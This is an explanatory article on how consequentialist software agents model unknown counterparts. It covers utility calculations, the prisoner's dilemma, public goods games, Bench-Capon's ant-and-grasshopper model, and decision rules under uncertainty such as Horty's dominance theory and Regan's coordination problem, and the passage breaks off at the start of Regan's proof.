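# Consequentialist software agents facing unknown counterparts

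## What is a consequentialist software agent, and what may it not know about others?

A consequentialist software agent is a computer program that predicts the outcome of each action it could take and picks the action whose predicted outcome scores best. Chess programs work this way, as do some programs that negotiate or trade. The name comes from moral philosophy, where consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Artificial intelligence researchers use the word without the moral claim. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, a reference article on AI alignment, applies it to any reasoning that chooses actions by predicting their results and preferring some results over others.

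Other people and programs complicate the forecast, because the results of an agent's action also depend on how they respond. Each of them is a *counterpart*, and the agent's *counterpart model* is its representation of what a counterpart can do and how it will choose. A chess program faces one opponent, and the rules define every move that opponent can make. A program that buys and sells on the internet may have almost no information about the people and programs it deals with.

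### The three parts

Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, describes what a programmer needs to build such an agent. The *transition model* records which joint actions (one action from each party) lead from one state of the world to another. The *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The *search procedure* examines the possible sequences of moves, including other parties' moves, and returns the agent's best option.

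A language-model agent from October 2026 has recognisably the same parts. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, built a system in which one model, the actor, proposes up to four things to say or do next. A second, smaller model then predicts several ways the other party might respond to each proposal, with a probability and an outcome value for each response. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average over possible replies *r*, weighted by how likely each reply is:

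$$EU(a) = \sum_r p(r \mid a)\, u(a, r)$$

Their worked example is a seller deciding whether to ask 90 dollars or 80. The buyer accepts 90 with probability 0.6 and otherwise walks away, so asking 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54 dollars on average. The buyer accepts 80 with probability 0.9, which makes that offer worth 72. A seller that simply assumed acceptance would ask for 90. Nothing about the seller's aims differs between the two calculations; the counterpart model alone reverses the choice. (Asking 90 becomes the better option once the chance of acceptance passes 0.8, so a moderate error about the buyer is enough to flip the answer back.)

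The effect also appears in simulated bargaining. With the same supervised training, agents in the customer's role averaged a utility of about 206 when their model predicted a single reply and about 261 when it predicted several replies with probabilities. The system is not a textbook maximiser, for two reasons. The actor receives the scores and then chooses for itself among the options that survive a filter, and the long-run values are calculated as if everyone will continue afterwards without the system's guidance.

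*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that AI agents learn their transition model in training, so engineers do not write it by hand. The model need not be a separate component. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that sufficiently general agents have learned a model that can predict how their environment evolves, without assuming that they have one. A related theorem in *Math for AI safety* concerns an agent that keeps choosing well while an experimenter alters parts of its environment or hides some of its observations. An observer can use those choices to reconstruct an approximate causal model of whatever affects the agent's utility, and the error bound shrinks to zero for an agent that always chooses optimally. Both results concern agents that already perform well across many tasks or conditions, and neither gives any assurance about a kind of counterpart that training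 never included.

### Whose good the agent pursues

The term "consequentialist" describes how an agent chooses but doesn't specify whose interests it counts. The seller above counts only its own revenue. A different designer could add the buyer's gain, or the gain of everyone affected, to the score without changing the other two parts. According to Bench-Capon, the designer is responsible for choosing the utility function.

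Philosophers disagree about whether a selfish agent counts as consequentialist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, some reserve the term for agent-neutral theories, in which the ranking of outcomes does not depend on who ranks them. Others use a broader definition that includes moral egoism, and even the absurd theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The broad definition is more useful for software, because a selfish bargaining program and an impartial one rely on the same kind of forecast and fail in the same way when it is wrong.

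Judging actions by their outcomes does not require a utility function either. According to the Alignment Forum, an agent can judge actions this way and still violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the consistency conditions under which an agent's preferences can be represented by probability-weighted averages of numerical scores. The seller's calculation does need such scores, because it multiplies them by probabilities.

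### Actual and expected consequences

If the seller asks 80 dollars and the buyer leaves, as happens one time in ten, whether the seller chose wrongly depends on whether actual or expected consequences count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Alice acted wrongly if actual consequences count, but rightly if expected consequences do. Some utilitarians who judge by actual consequences add that nobody should blame her.

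An agent can base a decision only on expected consequences, because the actual ones come later. Even then, they are a noisy guide to how good the decision was. Over a hundred such sales, asking 90 dollars brings in about 5,400 dollars and asking 80 brings in about 7,200, yet asking 90 is more likely than not to succeed on any single occasion.

"Expected" is also ambiguous, and this matters more for software than Alice's bad luck does. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a boy named Don feeds his little sister rotten meat without knowing that it makes people ill. Don could not have foreseen the illness, but a better-informed person could. An agent with a faulty counterpart model is in Don's position. It can maximise expected utility under its own probabilities and still choose an action that is worse under the correct ones. If the true chance that the buyer accepts 80 is 0.5, the seller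 still computes 72 and asks for 80, while anyone with the right figure would value that offer at 40 and ask for 90.

Most consequentialist philosophers treat overall utility as a standard for judging acts, but do not recommend calculating it before each one, just as a golfer need not solve the equations that govern the ball's flight. People who tend to miscalculate may do better by following habits or rules. A program that calculates utility before every act lacks this option, so errors in its forecasts directly affect what it does.

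### Three kinds of ignorance about a counterpart

A forecast about a counterpart can fail in three different ways, and a small online shop that ships goods on credit can face all three.

The shop may know that some customers pay on time and others pay a month late, but not know which kind a new customer is. Game theorists call each complete hypothesis about a counterpart's behaviour a *type*. A type gives the probability of each next action for every possible history of dealings. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) traces the idea to John Harsanyi's work of 1967. The agent starts with a probability for each type, revises those probabilities as it observes the counterpart, and uses them to plan its own actions.

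The list of types may also be wrong, a condition called *misspecification*. Suppose a fraudster pays promptly for five small orders, then takes a large sixth order and disappears without paying. The shop's software can represent an unpaid bill, but it has no type that behaves well in order to cheat later, so the five prompt payments only make it more confident that the customer is reliable. Such an agent ought to check whether its counterpart is behaving as its types predict, which is the question in the title of *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019). One practical reason lists end up too short is that an agent has to compute every type's predictions at every step. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) therefore recommends keeping the number of types small, which saves computation but, other things equal, makes the list more likely to omit the true type.

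Finally, the counterpart may be able to do something that the model leaves out altogether. The customer might pay by card, receive the goods, and then get the bank to reverse the payment. If the software's model has no such event as a reversal, the software assigns reversals no probability at all, not even a low one. This gap concerns the counterpart's *capability* (what it is able to do), whereas unknown types and misspecified lists concern its *disposition* (how it tends to choose among the things it can do).

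*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) treats this last case formally. Halpern and Rêgo observe that standard game theory assumes all players are aware of every possible move. That assumption fails in war, where one side may have technology the other has never heard of, and in finance, where some investors have never heard of certain hedging or tax strategies. Their simplest example has two players. A can stop the game at once, which gives each player 1, or pass the move to B. If B then plays "across", A gets 0 and B gets 2. B also has a move "down", which both players prefer to stopping at once. If A is aware of "down", A passes. If A has never conceived of it, A sees only the 0 and stops. A then misses a gain that B would willingly have provided, so this sort of ignorance hides chances to cooperate as well as exposing an agent to attack.

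An agent may remain unaware of a move even after gaining experience. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) describes games in which a player never learns of a move because rational players never make the plays that would reveal it. An agent can, however, be aware that it is missing something. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual" move, a placeholder for whatever the counterpart might do. The agent then makes its best guess about the payoffs that follow. They compare this to a chess program that stops searching at some depth and estimates the value of the position it has reached.

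### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research on strangers and cooperation uses two small games. Both are *social dilemmas*, in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate than if none do.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in 1950. In the version with the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod later used, each player either cooperates or defects, and the agent's payoff comes first:

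| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best response* is the action that earns a player most, given what the others do. Defecting is the best response both to a cooperator, where it earns 5 instead of 3, and to a defector, where it earns 1 instead of 0. One action *strictly dominates* another when it earns more whatever the others do, so defection strictly dominates cooperation here. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, since a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player who defects alone rises from 3 to 5.

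In the same table, cooperation dominates for an impartial agent whose utility is the sum of both payoffs. Cooperating yields 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 2 against a defector. But unselfish agents can still face the dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised October 2025) stresses that the payoffs need not represent self-interest. Two agents that each serve a different charity, and care nothing for themselves, face the original dilemma if the payoffs measure how well each charity does.

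### The public goods game and free-riding

The second game extends the problem to a group. In the laboratory version that Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, used, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, contributors or not. A token in the pot therefore returns 0.4 to the player who gave it up and 1.6 to the group as a whole. If every other player gives either everything or nothing, one player's earnings come out as follows:

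| Others who contribute all 20 | Player contributes 20 | Player contributes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

Keeping the tokens earns 12 more in every row, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy and the only Nash equilibrium leaves everyone with 20, when all could have had 32. A lone free-rider earns 44 while the three contributors get 24 each. The group's total is 128 when all contribute, 116 with one free-rider and 80 when nobody gives, and an agent that maximises the total should therefore contribute whatever the others do. The same structure appears whenever the multiplier lies between 1 and the number of players, as *Action Being Character* defines the game. (The encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma asks for a multiplier above 2, which would exclude this version, but the arithmetic above does not need it.)

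*Free-riding* means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes this from the case where nobody contributes, because then the incentive to free-ride has prevented the good from being produced and there is nothing to benefit from. In some free-rider problems, whether contributing is the better choice depends on what others do, so neither choice is dominant. For example, someone may prefer not to pay for a police force that millions of others support, but would join a neighbourhood patrol if there were no police.

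In a single round, a selfish agent should play its dominant strategy, but this is a poor predictor of what people do. *Action Being Character* reports that average contributions in experiments usually settle between 40 and 60 per cent of what players hold. Pfattheicher and Keller's 182 volunteers gave about 65 per cent over six rounds, though they could also pay to punish one another, which probably raised the figure.

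### Repetition and tit-for-tat

In a single round of either game, a selfish agent doesn't need a model of its counterpart, because its best response is the same against everyone. It does need one when the game is repeated, because the counterpart can respond to its move in later rounds. A player using *tit-for-tat*, the best-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. This is a simple case of *conditional cooperation*, which means cooperating only while the counterpart passes some test.

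Suppose that after each round there is a 90 per cent chance of another. Against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns an average of 30 points over the whole game, alternating between defection and cooperation earns about 26, and constant defection earns 14. Cooperation remains the best response as long as the chance of another round is at least two in three. Against a counterpart that always defects or always cooperates, the best response is still to defect. The result also depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If both know when the game ends, and each knows the other to be rational, they defect in the final round. Cooperating in the round before it then can't secure later cooperation, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

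Tit-for-tat is not a consequentialist agent, since it doesn't predict or score outcomes. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, nonetheless interpret it as implicitly forecasting that opening with cooperation may draw cooperation in return, and that answering defection with defection makes further defection less likely. The forecast holds only for counterparts that react. Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, the second against a field of 63 entries, but it came fourteenth out of fifty in the closest replication, about twenty-five years later. The winner, APavlov, played tit-for-tat for six rounds to identify its opponent, then switched to the strategy that did best against that kind of opponent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it won only because its designer had guessed correctly that few of the other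 entrants would cooperate unconditionally.

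## Why does an agent's best choice depend on what it expects others to do?

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish agent doesn't need to predict what its counterpart will do, because defecting earns more either way. Many decisions have no option that is best regardless of what others do. Bench-Capon uses Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper as an example of such a decision, and turns it into a model that a program could search.

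In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Modgil, 2017), each agent spends the summer either working or playing. Food is plentiful in summer, so an agent that plays does not go hungry until winter. Growing food for the winter is a full-time job and yields more than one agent needs, but the surplus does not keep through the following summer. An agent that played therefore has nothing to eat in winter and must ask a worker for food. The worker can feed both of them only by missing the feast it would otherwise enjoy. If it refuses, the player dies.

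In the fable, the ant refuses to feed the grasshopper, who starves. The same model covers the parable of the prodigal son, in which a son squanders his inheritance but his father takes him back and feeds him.

### Three diagrams of one story

Bench-Capon draws the story's transition model as three diagrams. Arrows between states stand for actions, and their labels show whether an action promotes or demotes pleasure or life.

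Each state in the individual diagram records whether a single agent is alive, how much food it has and what season it is. Playing promotes pleasure and working demotes it, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would play. After playing, the agent can only ask for food, and one arrow then leads to survival and another to death. The diagram shows that playing is risky, but not what determines whether the agent survives.

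The community diagram treats everyone as a single body that works, plays or does some of each. Unlike the individual diagram, it shows that if everyone plays, nobody has food to give and everyone dies. Bench-Capon recommends the community diagram for choosing a law for the whole community. It is much less useful to an agent planning its own summer, because it does not distinguish the agents that worked from those that played.

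The interaction diagram covers both agents, and its arrows stand for joint actions such as "the ant works and the grasshopper plays". In Bench-Capon and Modgil's version, five digits describe each state: whether the ant is alive, whether the grasshopper is alive, how much food each has, and the season. The story starts in summer at 11001, with both alive and neither holding any food. If the ant works while the grasshopper plays, they reach 11200, where the ant has surplus food and the grasshopper has none. The ant then either gives the grasshopper food or refuses, a choice the individual diagram did not explain.

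The grasshopper therefore survives a summer of play only if the ant works and then gives up its own pleasure to save the grasshopper. The interaction diagram lists these possibilities but not how likely they are. It also omits possibilities that its designer didn't think of, such as the grasshopper having a gun.

Even the arrows for begging and refusing depend on an assumption about the counterpart's culture. In *Arguments as a new perspective on character motive in stories*, Bex, Atkinson and Bench-Capon contrast the fable with the customs of the Ache people of South America, who do not treat food as belonging to whoever worked for it. In an Ache version, both characters have enough to eat if one works and the other plays, and trouble arises only if neither works. An agent that used the fable's diagram among the Ache would needlessly guard against being refused food.

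The interaction diagram also grows quickly with the number of agents. Two agents choosing between work and play have four joint actions, and ten agents have 1,024. In *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2017) shrink the diagram by grouping joint actions that have the same result for the agent making the choice. For example, a hungry agent needs to know whether any other agent will feed it, but not which one.

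### A numerical version

Bench-Capon's labels show that playing promotes pleasure and puts life at risk, but not how much it does either. The payoffs below for the two agents, A and B, are illustrative and do not come from the model.

| Summer | Winter | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | Both feast | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A works, B plays | A gives food | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A works, B plays | A refuses and feasts | 2 | −20 | −18 |
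| Both play | Nobody has food | −20 | −20 | −40 |

A selfish agent that works can count on 2, because it can refuse any request and feast. If it plays, it receives food with some probability *q* and otherwise starves:

$$EU(\text{play}) = 5q - 20(1-q) = 25q - 20$$

This exceeds 2 when *q* is above 0.88. Since the counterpart has to work and then give, *q* is the product of two probabilities. If the counterpart works with probability 0.9 and a worker gives with probability 0.9, *q* is only 0.81 and the agent should work. If the two probabilities are equal, each has to be above about 0.94 for playing to be the better choice.

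A selfish agent therefore has reason to free-ride when it is confident that its counterpart is generous. The same agent works if it expects to meet the ant of the fable and plays if it expects to meet the prodigal son's father. An agent that puts *q* at 0.95 expects 3.75 from playing, but if the true figure is 0.5 it gets −7.5 on average. Atkinson and Bench-Capon warn that agents tend to do badly in practice if they estimate *q* by assuming others are like themselves, as when an agent expects others to share because it would share.

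They find a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, for an agent that values the counterpart's payoff at half its own. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting on a certain cooperator is worth 5 and cooperating is worth 4.5. Against a certain defector, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 1.5. The agent should defect when the probability that its counterpart cooperates exceeds 0.67, so it exploits counterparts it trusts to cooperate and helps those it expects to defect. This pattern holds when the weight on the counterpart's payoff is between a quarter and two thirds. Below that range the agent always defects, and above it the agent always cooperates.

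### Two impartial agents

An impartial agent, which maximises the total, also needs to predict what its counterpart will do, because its best response is to do the opposite. One player and one worker who shares produce a total of 5, compared with 4 for two workers and −40 for two players. Two impartial agents that each expect the other to work will therefore both play, and both will starve. They share a goal and know the payoffs exactly, but they have no way to settle which of them will work.

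With the same figures, an impartial agent is more cautious than a selfish one because it counts both deaths. Let *r* be the probability that the counterpart works, and assume that any worker will share. Playing is worth 45*r* − 40 and working is worth 5 − *r*, so playing is better only when *r* exceeds 45/46, or about 0.98. If the two agents can't communicate and each chooses at random, they do best when each plays in one summer out of 46 on average. Their average total is then 4.02, hardly more than the 4 they would get by always working. If they could agree on whose turn it was to play, they would get 5.

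### Should the ant feed the grasshopper?

Suppose the ant has worked and the grasshopper has played. If only this winter counts, a selfish ant refuses to give food, because feasting is worth 2 to it and giving is worth nothing. An impartial ant gives, because their combined payoff is then 5 instead of −18.

Bench-Capon agrees that giving looks right at first, but argues that the ant should also consider later years. The grasshopper is hungry because it chose to play. Feeding the grasshopper endorses that choice and gives it no incentive to change, so the ant can expect the same request next winter. Refusing punishes the grasshopper for playing. Here Bench-Capon relies on simulations, reported in *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems*, in which norms collapse if nobody punishes those who break them.

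In an earlier paper, *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, Bench-Capon found refusal hard to justify by its consequences, since the grasshopper dies, and introduced justice as a separate value that outranks the grasshopper's life. Bench-Capon and Modgil then allowed that a more sophisticated utilitarianism might justify refusal by counting remote consequences such as the collapse of norms. The later article makes that case, but it also counts fairness as a good in itself, so its argument does not rest entirely on predictions about who will eat.

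Economists call the ant's predicament the Samaritan's dilemma, after a 1975 analysis by James Buchanan. Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, says it arises when actual or expected altruism gives the recipient an incentive to exploit the altruist, who then loses more than they meant to give. The damage can extend beyond the altruist. In a model by Glazer and Kondo (2010), a poor person who expects aid makes little effort, and welfare ends up lower than if nobody were altruistic.

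The illustrative payoffs do not produce that result. With one worker and one player, the total is 5 every year, so an impartial ant has no reason to object even if the same grasshopper plays every summer. But suppose playing and then eating is worth 3 instead of 5. A selfish grasshopper that is sure it can eat still plays, since 3 is more than 2, and the total drops to 3. Two selfish agents that expected no help would both work and reach 4. So whether an impartial agent should mind free-riding depends on how much the free-rider gains. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* makes the related point that altruism alone does not explain the dilemma in Buchanan's model, and that the helper must also dislike helping someone who gives nothing back.

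The kind of help matters too. Sescon finds that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's own effort, not when it complements it. Food given in winter completely replaces the grasshopper's summer work, while tools lent in spring would be useful only if the grasshopper planned to dig.

### Why the threat is hard to keep

Refusing food in winter changes the grasshopper's behaviour only if the grasshopper expects the refusal during the summer. By winter the grasshopper has already played, and an impartial ant that recalculates will feed it. Even with the lower value of 3, giving produces a total of 3 and refusing produces −18. A grasshopper that foresees this can ignore the ant's threats. *Altruism and Time Consistency* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1988) analyses such cases under the heading of the "fait accompli", and shows how one party can free-ride on the other's concern for it.

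It may also matter that the ant moves last. *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) contrasts Buchanan's dilemma with Gary Becker's "rotten kid theorem", in which a selfish child serves the whole family's interest because an altruistic parent will share the proceeds afterwards. The two have conflicting implications for what an altruist should do. Both outcomes can occur in the fable, because the selfish grasshopper's summer of play maximises the total when playing and eating is worth 5 and reduces it when the value is 3.

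Carrying out the threat is a poor way to reform anyone in this story. According to ProMarket, Buchanan thought that refusing help would push the recipient to start working, though the Samaritan would be distressed to see the recipient starve. Aesop's grasshopper dies, so only onlookers can learn from the refusal. With the value of 3, refusing lowers the total by 21, while each summer of free-riding it prevents raises the total by 1. To raise the total overall, it would have to prevent more than 21 such summers, even before counting the years of life the grasshopper loses. Preventing a summer in which both members of some other pair play adds far more, raising their total from −40 to 4. The consequentialist case for refusing therefore depends mainly on whether feeding one idler makes such a collapse likely.

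### Tolerance and taking turns

Bench-Capon calls the punishment "rather draconian" and considers letting a first or second offence pass. Bench-Capon and Modgil write this as two rules, that the ant must grant the first request for food and that it may grant only one. To follow these rules, an agent has to remember who has offended before, which the five-digit state cannot record.

A selfish grasshopper that knows the rules will take its free meal. Over ten years, with the original payoffs, it plays once and works nine times, which earns it 23 instead of 20, while the ant earns 18. This is a small loss for the ant in return for keeping alive a counterpart that may have misjudged it. But a second offence brings back the problem of the threat, and Bench-Capon accepts that the ant must eventually punish the grasshopper or the threat will be empty.

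Taking turns can leave both agents better off. If each plays every other summer and eats the other's food that winter, each averages 2.5 a year instead of 2. The agent that works first gives up its feast that year in exchange for the other's promise to work the next. If there is a constant chance *d* of another year, the first worker's expected total is 5*d*/(1 − *d*²), compared with 2/(1 − *d*) from working and feasting every year. Taking turns is therefore better for it when *d* exceeds two thirds, provided that the counterpart keeps its word. Bench-Capon suggests that workers in a larger group could produce enough for the communal feast and still give members an occasional sabbatical. An ant in such an arrangement should feed a hungry player, so whether an ant should share its food in winter depends on why the player has none.

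### Why should life outrank pleasure?

The selfish agent's caution in summer comes from the −20. If starving costs *D* points, playing is better when

$$q > \frac{D+2}{D+5}$$

The threshold is 0.4 when *D* is 0, 0.88 when *D* is 20 and 0.997 when *D* is 1,000. The agent cannot work out which value of *D* to use by predicting consequences more accurately.

Bench-Capon looks for an objective reason to put life first and rejects two candidates. If only pleasure counts, a community might reasonably choose a short and merry life over a long dull one, because only play produces net pleasure. Achilles, for example, was not thought worse of for choosing glory and an early death. The survival of the community is a better reason to work, since everyone dies if everyone plays, but Bench-Capon sees no decisive argument for putting the community's interests above one's own.

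As a solution, Bench-Capon proposes the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from bodily needs through safety, belonging and esteem to self-fulfilment. Lower needs should be met first. Food is at the bottom, the communal feast meets the need for belonging, and solitary play is at the top or just below it, so an agent should secure its winter food before it plays. Software has no such needs, but Bench-Capon wants agents that act in human society to respect the needs of the people in it.

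This ranking does not follow from consequences alone. The closest argument is that death deprives an agent of all its later pleasures. If a year of work and feasting is worth 2, an agent with ten such years ahead of it loses 20 by starving, which would account for the −20 in the table. But Bench-Capon and Modgil observe that a society in which everyone works has no net pleasure, because the feast only makes up for the toil. On that assumption, an agent that dies early loses no net pleasure, and one that counts only pleasure should play. The hierarchy avoids this result by adding a premise about which outcomes matter most, and any consequentialist agent needs some premise of that kind. Maslow's theory describes what motivates people, so concluding that an agent ought to rank outcomes in the same order takes a further step.

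It is also unclear how strictly to apply the order. If lower needs always come first, an agent could justify playing only if food were certain, and it would have to refuse every pleasure that carried any risk to life. If lower needs only carry more weight, the designer still has to choose a number for *D*, which the hierarchy doesn't provide.

In winter, the hierarchy also ranks the grasshopper's need for food above the ant's need for a feast, because it is more basic. Bench-Capon overrides the hierarchy here because the grasshopper broke the rule about working. An ant built to follow only the hierarchy would always give the grasshopper food, and a selfish grasshopper that knew this would play every summer.

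## How should an agent choose when it cannot say how likely others are to cooperate?

The agents in the earlier examples used a probability, such as the chance that a buyer accepts or that a worker shares food. An agent that meets a stranger may have no evidence for estimating such a probability. Decision theorists call this choice under *uncertainty*, as opposed to choice under *risk*, where the probabilities are known.

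Donald Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, describes a simple case of this kind. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button that they can push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other's choice. They share the payoff, so neither has anything to gain by exploiting the other:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

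### Four rules on one matrix

To maximise expected value, Whiff needs the probability *p* that Poof pushes. Pushing is worth 10*p* and not pushing is worth 6(1 − *p*), so pushing is better when *p* is above 0.375. If Whiff has no reason to favour either possibility, it might set *p* at one half and push, for an expected 5 instead of 3.

An agent using *dominance* compares two actions separately for each thing the counterpart might do. It rejects an action only if some alternative is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. Pushing is better than not pushing if Poof pushes and worse if Poof doesn't, so the agent can't reject either action by dominance.

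*Maximin* selects the action with the best worst case. Here the worst outcome of both actions is 0, so they tie. Maximin is more useful in the earlier food example, where two impartial agents who follow it both work and so both survive.

*Minimax regret* selects the action whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between the payoff an agent gets and the most it could have got, given what its counterpart did. Whiff's regret is 6 if it pushes and Poof doesn't, and 10 if it holds back and Poof pushes, so Whiff pushes.

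| Rule | Pushing | Not pushing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10*p* | 6(1 − *p*) | Push if *p* > 0.375 |
| Dominance | Not dominated | Not dominated | Either |
| Maximin (worst payoff) | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Minimax regret (greatest regret) | 6 | 10 | Push |

With two actions and two possible moves by the counterpart, minimax regret always agrees with expected value at even odds, because both rules compare the same two differences (here 10 and 6). So although minimax regret doesn't require a probability, it contains no more information about Poof than a guess of one half does. An agent that follows it earns 0 every time against a counterpart that never pushes.

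Nor does it reliably bring two agents together. Regan changes one number in the matrix, so that the payoff is 5 if Whiff alone pushes:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 5 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

At even odds, Whiff expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so it pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so it doesn't. They end up with 5, less than if neither had pushed. Minimax regret produces the same mismatch. So does maximin, because Whiff can guarantee 5 by pushing and Poof can guarantee 5 by not pushing. Under maximin, the mismatch occurs even if the changed payoff is only slightly above 0. Two agents can therefore fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing, know the same payoffs and follow the same rule.

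### Horty's dominance act utilitarianism

The philosopher John Horty built a moral theory on dominance. In *Agency and obligation* (1996), he adapted the idea from the study of choice under uncertainty, and he later developed it in the book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). According to the review *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty*, the book does without expected value and treats statements about what agents will do as neither true nor false in advance. On that view, Whiff cannot treat Poof's act as a settled fact when choosing its own.

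Bench-Capon quotes Horty's definitions. In them a *state* is a combination of actions by all the other agents:

- Action K′ *weakly dominates* action K if the results of K′ are at least as good as those of K in every state.
- K′ *strongly dominates* K if K′ weakly dominates K and K does not weakly dominate K′. In other words, K′ is at least as good in every state and better in some.
- An action is right whenever no alternative strongly dominates it.

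Strong dominance is easier to achieve than the strict dominance of the prisoner's dilemma, which requires an action to be better in every state.

Chance may leave several outcomes possible even after every agent has acted. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, give the formal version that covers this. Let K ∩ S be the set of histories (complete courses of events) that remain possible when the agent does K and the others do S. Then K′ weakly dominates K if, for every state S,

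$$Value(h) \le Value(h') \quad \text{for all } h \in K \cap S \text{ and } h' \in K' \cap S$$

So in each state, even the worst outcome of K′ must be at least as good as the best outcome of K. An agent *ought* to bring something about only if every undominated action guarantees it. Whiff therefore has no obligation either to push or to hold back.

The advantage of this theory is that an agent can apply it knowing only what its counterpart can do, not what it is likely to do. Where the theory does recommend an action, the recommendation holds whatever the counterpart chooses. For example, an impartial agent in the prisoner's dilemma should cooperate with anyone.

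However, Horty's theory often permits too much. If Whiff pushes and Poof doesn't, both have acted rightly by Horty's standard, yet the payoff is 0. Ordinary act utilitarianism judges an act by its results given what the others actually do. By that standard both acts are wrong, because either agent could have improved the result by choosing differently. Horty's theory also permits both agents in the food example to play, and if they do, both starve.

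A designer can get more definite verdicts by adjusting the values, but this may only hide a judgement about probability. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply the theory to a self-driving car stuck behind a slower one. Because overtaking risks a head-on collision, they value every history in which the car stays in its lane above every history in which it overtakes, so staying dominates. But this ranking puts even a safe, time-saving overtake below waiting. If the designer valued safe overtaking above waiting, neither action would dominate, and the choice would depend on how likely a collision was.

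Later work in the same tradition explicitly reintroduces probabilities. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define the best action by its expected value and treat other agents as part of the environment's randomness. Bentzen (2011) instead extends Horty's "ought" to situations in which agents trust one another.

Bench-Capon objects that the theory still needs a complete list of possible outcomes. Maximin and minimax regret need one too. Suppose Poof can also rewire the buttons, so that the payoff is −20 if Whiff pushes and 0 if it doesn't. Pushing now has a worst case of −20 and a greatest regret of 20, so both rules select not pushing. An agent whose matrix omits the rewiring would still push under minimax regret. Bench-Capon concludes that in a situation the designer did not foresee, an agent is equally unable to predict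 actual consequences, assess probabilities or work out which actions dominate.

### Two right acts, one poor result

Regan asks two things of a consequentialist theory. Any agent that satisfies the theory should produce the best results it can, given what the others do. And if everyone satisfies it, the group should produce the best results that any combination of acts could achieve. In Regan's sense, an agent satisfies a theory only if it does what the theory requires, so trying is not enough.

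Regan calls a theory *adaptable* if the agents who satisfy it, however few or many, together produce the best results possible given how everyone else behaves. An adaptable theory meets both demands. The word refers to this joint success, not to coping with new situations.

Act utilitarianism meets the first demand by definition but fails the second. Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. Each has acted rightly, because pushing alone would have lowered the payoff from 6 to 0, yet the pair gets 6 when it could have had 10. Each would also have acted rightly if both had pushed, so act utilitarianism allows the best result without guaranteeing it.

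One reply is that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push. Regan accepts that this may be obvious, but argues that it does not follow from act utilitarianism, under which Whiff should hold back if Poof does not push, whatever the reason.

Another reply appeals to symmetry. The agents are in identical positions, so they should do the same thing, and the best thing for both to do is push. Regan tests this on a case where the payoff is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. If both agents follow the symmetry argument, they push and get 3, although they would get 4 if only one pushed.

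Whiff might also reason that Poof, as an act utilitarian, will match whatever Whiff does, so pushing leads to 10 and holding back leads to 6. This assumes that Poof would act rightly whatever Whiff did, which is a stronger assumption than that Poof in fact acts rightly. If the same were true of Whiff, each agent's choice would both determine the other's and depend on it, which Regan finds paradoxical.

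Even an agreement to push does not solve the problem. Whiff should keep it if Poof does and break it otherwise. Both can therefore break the agreement and still satisfy act utilitarianism.

### Regan's proof

Regan then argues that the fault is not peculiar to act utilitarianism. It affects every theory that tells agents only which acts to perform:

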